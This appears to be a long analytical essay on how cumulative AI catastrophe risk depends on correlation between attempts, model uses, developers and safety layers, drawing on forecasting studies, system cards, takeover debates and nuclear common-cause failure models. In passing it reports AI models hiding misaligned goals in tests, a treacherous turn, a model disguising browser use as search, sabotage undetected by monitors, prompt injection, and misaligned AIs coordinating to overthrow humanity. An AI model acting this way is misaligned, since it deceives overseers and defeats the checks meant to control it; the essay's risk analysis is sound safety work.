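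Comments on the post showed that this distinction was not quite right. One commenter pointed out that risk from pure chance need not compound. If an AI's values were set at random when it was first switched on, with a 5% chance of being bad, the risk after ten years would still be 5%, because there was only one draw. Another commenter gave an example in which risk from ignorance does compound. Suppose 1% of all possible questions would make an otherwise aligned AI behave dangerously, and its user doesn't know which. Each new question then carries a roughly independent 1% risk, and 100 questions carry a total risk of about 63%.

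The same commenter pointed out that independence is the property that matters, and the writer agreed. Labeling uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic doesn't settle whether attempts are independent, and ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* found that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other.

Uncertainty about the size of a recurring risk lowers the cumulative risk, but the first commenter added that uncertainty about whether a one-off risk might recur can raise it. Someone who is sure that the 5% risk arises only once will put the five-year total at 5%. If they instead give a 50% probability to the risk arising afresh every month, the total rises to about 50%.

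The writer still gave a lot of weight to models in which an AI has a roughly constant risk of becoming dangerous each second it runs. The commenter who had brought up independence suggested estimating the chance that the system ever becomes dangerous during its whole period of use, because people have better intuitions about that. The writer replied that the risk per second still matters, because developers may want to run a risky system for a limited time while they prepare for later dangers.

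### No discount for the first attempt

Shared uncertainty lowers the cumulative risk only from the second attempt onward. The first attempt carries a 5% risk whether or not the attempts are independent, so the fall in cumulative risk from 40.1% to 14.4% gives someone deciding whether to make that attempt no reason to think it is safer.

When the risk of every attempt depends on a shared fact, such as how hard alignment is, the case for limiting the number of attempts becomes weaker. Stopping after one attempt instead of ten avoids 35 percentage points of risk if the attempts are independent, but only about 9 in the easy-or-hard example. The case for finding out how hard alignment is before anyone begins becomes stronger. In the same example, if a reliable test could identify the hard world in advance and every developer then held back, the cumulative risk over ten attempts would fall from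 14.4% to 4.4%. If every attempt carried its own independent 5% risk, there would be no shared fact for such a test to find.

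## Many copies and uses of one model

When each developer or each model counted as one attempt, n ranged from 5 to 200. If each use of a model counts as an attempt, n is in the billions. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If each sent between one and ten messages a week, that would be 1.2 billion to 12 billion uses. Other companies send requests to OpenAI's models from their own software, and earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported handling more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute for them. If an average request takes 2,000 tokens, that is about 11 billion requests a day.

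If each use carried an independent one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk would be 63% over a billion uses and 99.995% over ten billion. But one model handles all of these uses, and that model may lack the flaw that would cause a catastrophe.

### A trait that every copy shares

Some failures happen by chance in individual uses of a model. People send different requests, and the model picks its words partly at random, so even the same request can get a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, criticises current safety tests for ignoring this randomness in the answers.

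Other failures require a trait in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which are the same in every copy. Either all the copies have a trait like this, such as a hidden goal, or none do.

Ordinary software similarly combines fixed faults with chance. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that a program does not wear out as hardware does. Its faults are there from the beginning, so it is either correct or incorrect, but its failures look random because its inputs arrive by chance. For a single program receiving n inputs, they use the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assuming that the probability of failure per input, p, stays constant.

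Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance (q) that its new model has a dangerous trait. If it does, each use has a one-in-a-million chance (r) of triggering the trait. The average risk per use is q times r, or two in a hundred million. Treating the uses as independent and putting that average into the formula gives a cumulative risk of more than 99.99% over a billion uses.

That answer is wrong, because no amount of use can give the model a trait that it lacks. The risk cannot exceed 2%. The correct calculation is

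cumulative risk = q[1 − (1 − r)^n],

which is the earlier formula for an unknown shared risk, with r and 0 as the two possible values.

| Uses (n) | If uses were independent at p = qr | Correct cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 1 million | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 million | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 100 million | 86.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | 2.0% |

The two calculations nearly agree until the number of uses approaches a million, which is about when a model with the trait would first show it. By three million uses, the correct figure has reached 95% of its upper limit, so further uses add very little.

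Both calculations give an average of 20 triggerings over a billion uses. If the uses were independent, almost every deployment would have about 20. In the correct calculation, 98% of deployments have none and 2% have about a thousand. If a single triggering is survivable, a developer in the 2% would probably see one within the first few million uses and could withdraw the model. If a single triggering is a catastrophe, the number that would have followed it doesn't matter.

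When the risk comes from a trait of the model, each separately trained model counts as one attempt. If ten models each have an independent 2% chance of having the trait, the chance that at least one has it is 18.3%, however many people use them. Independence is doubtful if the developer trained the models in similar ways or built several products on one base model. When the risk comes from chance failures during use, each use counts as an attempt.

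If the trait is not triggered in a million uses, the probability that the model has it falls from 2% to about 0.75%, and after ten million such uses it falls to about one in a million. This holds only if r is the same for every use. A trait that stays hidden until the model has access to some important system, as in a treacherous turn, could go untriggered through any number of harmless conversations. The 2% ceiling would still hold, but those conversations would not lower it.

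The ceiling holds only if the other 98% of models are perfectly safe. Suppose instead that a model without the trait has a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in each use. Over a billion uses, that adds about 9.3 percentage points to the 2% risk from the trait, for a total of 11.3%.

### Failures too rare to appear in testing

A model that fails at random, on average once in ten million uses, will probably pass a test of a million uses, since the chance of seeing a failure is 9.5%. Over a billion uses it will fail about a hundred times. If each of OpenAI's users sent it one message a week, it would fail about 120 times a week.

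Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that developers may test a model on thousands of examples and then deploy it to handle billions of queries a day. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test on a million prompts would probably find no failures, but ten billion prompts in deployment would produce about a hundred.

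If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in N independent tests is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N when p is small. So N independent tests with no failures show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. The same reasoning gave an upper limit of roughly 4.6% a year from the 64 years without nuclear use.

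A million tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at three in a million. A rate just under that would produce nearly 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the cumulative risk over n uses is no more than 5%. The failure rate per use must then be below about 0.051/n. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 58n tests without a failure, or 58 billion tests for a deployment of a billion uses.

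The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers would recognise a failure. If either assumption is wrong, the true limit is higher than 3/N.

### Butler and Finelli on testing software

Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion about software for aircraft, nuclear reactors and other systems on which lives depend. These systems had to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours.

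A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would need about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure is a very poor basis for an estimate. To distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with acceptable error rates, they would need three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

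Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment on six programs and projected how each would improve as programmers removed its bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.077% after five corrections. It would need about 17 corrections to reach the required reliability, and finding the last bug would take some 22 billion test cases. Even if testing ran a thousand times faster than the program did in service, that would take 42 years. Across the six programs, the time ranged from 19 to 66 years.

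AI developers can run far more than 10,000 copies at once, so the 1991 figures in years don't apply. But users also run many copies at once, and the number of uses grows along with the number of tests. Faster computers do not change the ratio of 58 tests to one use. One advantage for testers is that a result for one copy holds for all others with the same weights and settings.

### Forecasting from a small test

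Nobody can test at the scale of deployment, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring how close a model comes to failing on each test query, even when it doesn't fail.

The elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses nine times out of nine might still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

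Jones and colleagues then rank the queries by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line for many kinds of data. Extending the line gives a forecast of the level that one query in 100,000 reaches, which the test was too small to measure.

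Jones and colleagues use these forecasts to calculate the aggregate risk, their term for the cumulative risk over n queries. They use the formula for developers with different risks, with queries in place of developers. Multiplying is valid here because the weights are fixed, so the random choices in one answer don't affect those in another. They found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

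They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

- When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings, 72% were.
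- The average error across all settings was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands.
- The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safe.
- For aggregate risk, with tests of 1,000 queries, the average error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

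In a separate experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of the model choosing that option across many sets of instructions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

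Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, 500 times as many as in their largest test. A billion uses would be a million times as many as in that test. They think the line would continue. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a reliability model that is accurate for moderately reliable software would stay accurate for very reliable software, and no experiment of feasible length can test whether it does.

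Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if the test lacks a rare kind of query that occurs in real use, the line describes only the ordinary queries and the forecast can be far too low. They tried the method on eleven language models, using real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic and looking for answers that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. Their remedy is to train the model until its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But the training works on known kinds of failure. If only an unforeseen input can trigger a trait, the forecaster would have no data on it to extrapolate from.

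### Rates of unwanted behaviour in real use

Developers can also replay real conversations to forecast how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took about 1.3 million conversations with older models from August 2025 to March 2026, removed the last answer from each and had a newer model write another. An AI grader then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the researchers compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

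OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. At that rate, a billion answers would contain about 350,000 cases. This is a minor deception, not a catastrophe, but it shows that a developer can misjudge the rate of a fairly common behaviour by a factor of twenty. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the real product, which they expect to reduce.

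Replaying has an advantage over ordinary tests for catching models that behave well only when they recognise a test, because replays are harder to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, but only about 5% of replayed conversations and about 5% of real ones.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, yet behaviour just under that rate would occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed 100,000 older conversations from a public dataset. They reported that a behaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of answers for a sample of that size to have a 95% chance of including it, which follows from the rule of three.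 Their errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours associated with agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) than for other behaviours. Agents also have the most opportunity to do serious harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a behaviour never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 18,000 on its rate per task. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

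The card also has figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks in OpenAI's own test, up from 96.23%. If attacks succeeded independently, an attacker would need about 330 tries for a 50% chance of success, compared with 18 before. But attackers choose what to try next and learn from failures, so they partly control n, the number of tries. There may also be a few weak points, not visible in the average, where an attack works nearly every time.

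The largest clean record comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months and none triggered the highest severity level. If 20 million sessions were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of such alerts below 1.5 in ten million. That limit covers only cases the monitor would flag, and the system card reports that Astra, when told to try, could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected by the internal monitors.

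## Catastrophe from any single failure or only from every failure

Situations with the same number of possible failures can differ in how many failures it takes to do the damage. If five guests know about a surprise party, any one of them can spoil it by talking. Someone who sets five alarm clocks oversleeps only if all five fail to ring. A hospital ward that has five nurses on a shift and needs three to stay open closes if three or more are off sick.

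- Under the any-failure condition, catastrophe follows if at least one attempt fails, as with the party.
- Under the all-failure condition, catastrophe follows only if every attempt, or every protection, fails, as with the clocks.
- Under the threshold condition, catastrophe follows if at least k of the n attempts fail, as with the ward, where k is 3.

If catastrophe requires at least k failures in n attempts, then k = 1 means that any single failure is enough, and k = n means that every attempt must fail. The formula for cumulative risk treats AI catastrophe as the k = 1 case.

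A shared cause of failure makes the sleeper more likely to oversleep, because a power cut silences every clock that runs on mains electricity. But it makes the host's secret safer. If the guests either all keep it or all let it slip, telling five of them is no riskier than telling one.

### Five attempts at 10%

Suppose there are five attempts, each with a 10% chance of failure. If they are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41.0%, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1^5, or 0.001%. If they are perfectly correlated, all five fail together 10% of the time and otherwise none does, so both chances are 10%. Compared with independence, perfect correlation cuts the any-failure risk to about a quarter and multiplies the all-failure risk by 10,000.

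| Failures needed for catastrophe | Independent | Perfectly correlated | Highest possible under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 41.0% | 10% | 50% |
| At least 2 | 8.1% | 10% | 25% |
| At least 3 | 0.86% | 10% | 16.7% |
| At least 4 | 0.046% | 10% | 12.5% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 10% | 10% |

The "independent" and "perfectly correlated" columns each add up to 50%. The chance of at least one failure, plus the chance of at least two, and so on up to n, always equals the expected number of failures, which is 0.5 here. Correlation doesn't change the expected number, so if it lowers the risk at one threshold, it must raise the risk at another.

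With these numbers, correlation already raises the risk of catastrophe when it takes two failures to cause one. This depends on p, the risk per attempt. If p were 40%, the chance of two or more failures would be 66.3% under independence and 40% under perfect correlation, so correlation would lower the risk.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Some limits apply no matter how the attempts depend on one another. The probability that at least one fails is never below the largest individual failure probability and never above the sum of those probabilities. The probability that all fail is never above the smallest individual failure probability, because they can't all fail unless the safest one does.

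If three developers have failure risks of 1%, 5% and 25%, the chance that at least one fails is between 25% and 31%, and the chance that all three fail is between 0% and 1%, depending on how the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chances are 29.5% and 0.0125%. The assumption of independence therefore makes little difference here if any single failure would cause a catastrophe, but if a catastrophe requires all three to fail, the risk could be up to 80 times the independent figure.

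The last column of the table comes from similar reasoning. In 100 series of five attempts at 10% each, there are 50 failures on average. If a catastrophe takes three failures, 50 failures can cause at most 16.7 catastrophes. Reaching that limit requires failures to come in groups of exactly three, whereas perfect correlation groups them in fives. Perfect correlation is therefore not the worst case for thresholds between one and n.

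### Which condition fits AI catastrophe

Many people who worry about a single bad system think that attack is easier than defence. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a defender has to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one. A misaligned AI therefore beats the whole defence if it wins in any one domain sufficient for takeover. The post calls this the "single domain theorem". It is true by definition, so the dispute is over how many such domains exist. The post rates biology as strongly favouring attackers, though it calls its ratings speculative. It also points out that an aligned AI has to obey the law on its owners' behalf, while a misaligned one can hack servers, steal money and manipulate people. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may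 not trust good AGIs enough to let them mount a defence. If these arguments are right, any single failure is enough for catastrophe.

Others think that aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, so catastrophe would require most or all systems to fail. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. He wrote that if the world's strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) defended the scenario against his criticism. Tom Davidson, who had defended the case for several projects against Scher, commented there that Buterin's view should make people much happier about a world in which only one lab solves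 alignment. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failure, the risk of catastrophe is 0.001% when all must fail, compared with 41.0% when one failure is enough.

A third position is that catastrophe depends on how much capability misaligned AIs hold. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in their draft *The Polarity Problem* that humanity could survive a world of many superintelligent AIs (ones far more capable than people) as long as a "critical mass" of them are aligned, which is a threshold condition. Kokotajlo holds a related view, that it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned but not for the most powerful ones. Under either version, the number of developers that fail is not enough to determine the outcome, because a failure at a large developer matters more than one at a small one. Suppose five developers hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of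 all AI capability, each developer's AIs have an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, and catastrophe follows if misaligned AIs hold more than half of all capability. The risk is 2.8%. With equal shares it would be 0.86%, and if one developer held more than half it would be 10%, because only that developer's failure could cause catastrophe.

### When a large population of AIs is safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support their position with a thought experiment in which each new AGI has only a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If many AGIs survive, about 10% of them should be aligned, by the law of large numbers, so humanity almost certainly has some advocates. They think the second outcome is probably better, but note that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

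The conclusion depends on the size of the critical mass. With 100 independent AGIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98%, but the chance that at least 20 are aligned is about 0.2%. The large population is therefore far safer than a single AGI with the same 10% chance if survival takes five aligned AGIs, but far more dangerous if it takes 20. A larger population makes the aligned share more predictable, which helps only if that share is enough for survival.

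It also assumes that the AIs fail independently. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts that a balance of power between AIs would keep them in check as it does people. Humans vary enormously, he writes, but AI companies broadly share training and alignment techniques, which "may fail in a correlated way", and all the systems may even derive from a few base models. If the 100 AGIs were all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of a good outcome would be 10%, the same as for one. Amodei also thinks that a small misaligned fraction might exploit technologies that favour attackers, in which case good AIs might not be able to protect people even if failures were independent.

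### Lead times and alliances

Aligned AIs can contain a misaligned one only if they are ready in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three durations: how long the first AGI takes to prepare an attack, how long the second takes to prepare a defence, and how far the second lags behind the first. The attack succeeds if preparing it takes less time than the lag and the defence preparation combined.

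Assuming their figures are in days, suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes three, and the second AGI is 15 days behind the first. The defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, so both AGIs survive. If the attack takes six days and the second AGI is 60 days behind, a defence that still takes three days is ready 57 days too late. When they allow for some uncertainty in each duration, the chance that only one AGI survives is about 0.3% with the 15-day lag and almost 100% with the 60-day lag.

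Attack can be easier than defence at low levels of spending and harder at high ones. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one weakness in a computer system, the defence works only if they find the same one. A defender with the resources to find and repair nearly all the weaknesses leaves the attacker with little to use.

If the first AGI defeats all the others, the total risk is the chance that this AGI is misaligned, however many other developers were trying. That assumes an aligned AGI would also stop its rivals. If its owners or the law would hold it back, while a misaligned one would attack, then every further AGI adds another chance of catastrophe, like another draw from Scher's urn, and a single failure is again enough.

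Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how long a lead a misaligned superintelligence would need to defeat aligned AIs. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind would lose, perhaps because the superintelligence would think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought being six months behind was fine, because broad physical infrastructure takes years to build and that would slow the takeover too. Their disagreement is partly about what a takeover would physically require, since a plan that needs factories and robots gives others time to respond, but one that needs only a pathogen may not.

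Misaligned AIs might also cooperate. Lukas Finnveden commented that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter thought that one of three such AIs might prefer a deal with people, such as 80% of all future resources for defeating the other two, to a three-way split. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal. Finnveden agreed that his prediction was not certain, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much. If misaligned AIs do cooperate, their shares of capability add up, but if they fight one another, two of them may be less dangerous than one.

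Shares of power can also shift over time. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, a sudden breakthrough lets whoever finds it take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the worry that good values may not be able to compete in the long run with values that aim only at growth and power. If so, an aligned majority today would not guarantee one later.

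The arguments about how many AI failures a catastrophe would take rest on models, analogies and thought experiments, not data. The any-failure condition, under which one failure is enough, seems most plausible for attacks that one AI could finish before anyone else responds. The threshold condition, under which at least k failures are needed, seems most plausible for slower takeovers through the economy or the military. A single estimate of catastrophe risk that covers both kinds can't rely on one value of k.

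More projects would shorten the lag between one AGI and the next, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count as a gain for safety. But they add that more projects would also make humanity less likely to decide never to build power-seeking AGIs, and make any that appear harder to detect and disable. They conclude that more projects may not make people safer overall.

### Protections within developers

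The all-failure condition is easier to defend within a single developer, which can place several protections between a dangerous AI and the world, so that a catastrophe happens only if they all fail. If a catastrophe at one developer is enough to harm everyone, the any-failure condition applies across developers, so it takes only one developer whose protections all fail.

Suppose each of five developers has built a dangerous AI and relies on three protections, such as safety training, tests before release and monitoring during use. Each protection fails to stop the AI 40% of the time.

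- If everything is independent, all three protections fail at a given developer with probability 0.4^3, or 6.4%. The chance that this happens at one or more of the five is 1 − 0.936^5, or 28.2%.
- If only the protections are perfectly correlated, the three are worth no more than one, so each developer fails 40% of the time. The total risk is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92.2%.
- If only the developers are perfectly correlated, safety training works at all five or at none, and the same is true of tests and of monitoring. The five developers then count as one, and the total risk is 6.4%.
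- If both are perfectly correlated, one event decides everything and the total risk is 40%.

| | Developers independent | Developers perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Protections independent | 28.2% | 6.4% |
| Protections perfectly correlated | 92.2% | 40% |

Correlation between protections raises the risk of catastrophe, while correlation between developers lowers it, so saying that AI failures are correlated means little without specifying which ones. The distinction also affects whether developers should share their safety methods.

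Whether full correlation raises or lowers the total risk depends on the number of developers. Full correlation gives a total of 40%. Independence gives 28.2% with five developers, 37.1% with seven, 41.1% with eight and 73.4% with 20, so full correlation gives the lower total when there are eight or more developers.

Amodei recommends that a company make its models safe "in several different, independent ways", by training a model's values, examining its internal workings and monitoring it in use. But a single ability can let a model get past several protections at once. He reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release checks, and he worries that a misaligned model could hide its intentions in such tests. A model that could also tell when it was being monitored might get past both the tests and the monitoring.

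*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives a fictional example in which some protections fail and others work. An AI that manages logistics hides a misaligned goal from checks before its release and from routine inspections of its behaviour afterwards. It copies itself onto other systems and breaks into warehouse controls. A separate security agency notices unusual network traffic, an independent monitor notices the AI's heavy use of computing power, and people then isolate its servers and shut it down. Both checks for signs of bad intentions fail. The monitors that catch the AI use different data and are run by someone else. Because the example is fictional, it isn't evidence that real monitors would succeed, but it shows what independence between protections would require.

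### How *AI Survival Stories* combines its probabilities

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the all-failure condition to humanity as a whole. They describe four ways in which people could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
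- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable AIs that do have such a reason.

They treat these as four layers of protection, all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed. This is the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

The paper calculates the risk of destruction by multiplying the probabilities that the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight fail, each conditional on the failure of all the earlier layers. If each layer has a 50% chance of success on those terms, the risk is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. A 10% chance for each layer gives a risk of 65.6%, and a 90% chance gives 0.01%. In one of the paper's intermediate examples, the four layers have chances of success of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the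 order above, for a risk of 21.6%.

As with a series of attempts, multiplying conditional probabilities is correct whether or not the layers are independent. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a castaway who could be rescued by either of two boat companies. The castaway's chances depend on how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. If a storm would keep both away, that probability is lower than the second company's usual rate of sending boats.

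These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. People may think about how likely oversight is to work in general, rather than in a world where science has raced ahead, no ban exists and the AIs are misaligned. Cappelen and colleagues note that strategic conflict between AIs and people, which makes alignment harder, also makes AIs harder to control. If someone gives oversight a 50% chance of working without taking this into account, but its chance given that alignment has failed is only 20%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 10%, with the other three layers each at 50%.

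For someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, the paper gives a risk range of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75^4 is 0.316. The paper also gives 6,561 as the ratio between the optimist's and pessimist's estimates of survival, but it is the ratio between their estimates of destruction. Neither error affects the main conclusion that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%. Cappelen and colleagues also give a shorter argument for that conclusion. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must together have at least a 75% chance of succeeding in the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5%.

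The paper also contains an any-failure argument about its oversight layer. Oversight would have to work for thousands of years, across different AIs in different places, and one failure could be enough. Cappelen and colleagues write that small risks accumulate over time unless they are perfectly correlated. This holds if the risk at each moment is real. But if the oversight may have no flaw, the total risk cannot exceed the chance that it has one, like the 2% ceiling for a trait shared by every copy of a model. Their case for near-certain failure therefore also depends on the claim that AIs will keep gaining new abilities that existing safety methods do not cover, so that each period brings new flaws.

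## Common-cause failure models from engineering

Nuclear power plants have redundant equipment so that a safety system fails only if all its backups fail too. A plant has several pumps to cool the reactor and several diesel generators to power them, and often one of each is enough. If each pump fails to start once in 1,000 tries, then assuming independent failures, the chance that two pumps both fail is one in a million, and the chance that three all fail is one in a billion. Engineers no longer accept such figures, because pumps in the same plant share designs, rooms, cables and repair crews, which can make them fail together.

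### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables when the flame set fire to the foam sealing the cables into a wall. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged about 1,600 cables. One of the two running reactors lost all its emergency cooling systems. Operators used pumps not meant for emergencies to keep its core covered with water, and the core was not damaged. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its review group's account in 1976 as *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*.

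The emergency pumps were intact, but they stopped working at the same time because the cables that powered and controlled them ran close to one another. Having several pumps therefore gave no protection against a fire in that spot.

Later that year, WASH-1400, a government study of reactor accidents, brought such failures into risk calculations under the name "common mode" failures. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, traces the history from there. Critics thought WASH-1400's numbers for these failures were poorly founded, and engineers spent the next decade developing better methods.

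### Causes and coupling factors

The NRC's 1998 guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, set the vocabulary that US engineers still use for common-cause failures. Such a failure requires both a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the condition that explains why a unit failed, such as a fire or an incorrect repair procedure. The coupling factor is the shared feature that lets the same cause reach several units. At Browns Ferry, the root cause was the fire and the coupling factor was the location of the cables.

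A common-cause component group is a set of units, usually similar ones, that engineers think are likely to fail from the same cause. The US standard for plant risk studies requires analysts to consider four coupling factors when they form these groups: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. But NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) notes that there is no guidance on how to weigh them. For instance, nobody has settled whether two otherwise similar generators belong in separate groups because different companies made them.

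Backups with different designs can still fail from a shared cause. The Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had some backup pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines, so that a loss of electricity would not stop them all. In 1998 both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest model, which Fleming proposed in 1975, splits each unit's failure probability into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that affect every unit in the group at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that unit.

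Suppose ten AI developers each make one attempt with a 5% risk, and β is 0.1. The shared part of the risk is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, and each developer's own part is 4.5%. No attempt fails only if the shared cause doesn't occur, which has a probability of 99.5%, and all ten developers also avoid their own causes, which has a probability of 0.955^10, or 63.1%. Multiplying these gives 62.8%, so the cumulative risk is 37.2%. In general,

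P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)^n.

All ten attempts fail if the shared cause occurs or if, without it, ten separate causes occur together:

P(all fail) = βp + (1 − βp)((1 − β)p)^n.

The second term is so small with ten attempts that the answer is almost exactly βp.

| β | At least one of ten fails | At least three fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 1.2% | one in ten trillion |
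| 0.1 | 37.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 34.2% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 24.3% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Cumulative risk falls slowly as β rises, and β would have to reach about 0.62 to halve it from 40.1% to 20%. The chance that all ten attempts fail, which is the number plant engineers care about, rises enormously as soon as β is above zero. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 tries, a β of 0.1 raises the chance of losing both from one in a million to about one in 10,000. A third pump would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

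The total risk for a developer is slightly under p because the shared cause and the developer's own cause could both occur in the same attempt. At a β of 0.5, the total is 4.94% instead of 5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

The model also holds p fixed while β varies, so it describes how to divide a known risk. If ten developers who each have an independent 5% risk all adopt a new tool with a 0.5% chance of a fatal flaw, the flaw adds to the 5% and raises the cumulative risk from 40.1% to 40.4%. Sharing something lowers the cumulative risk only if it replaces risks that the developers would otherwise have run separately.

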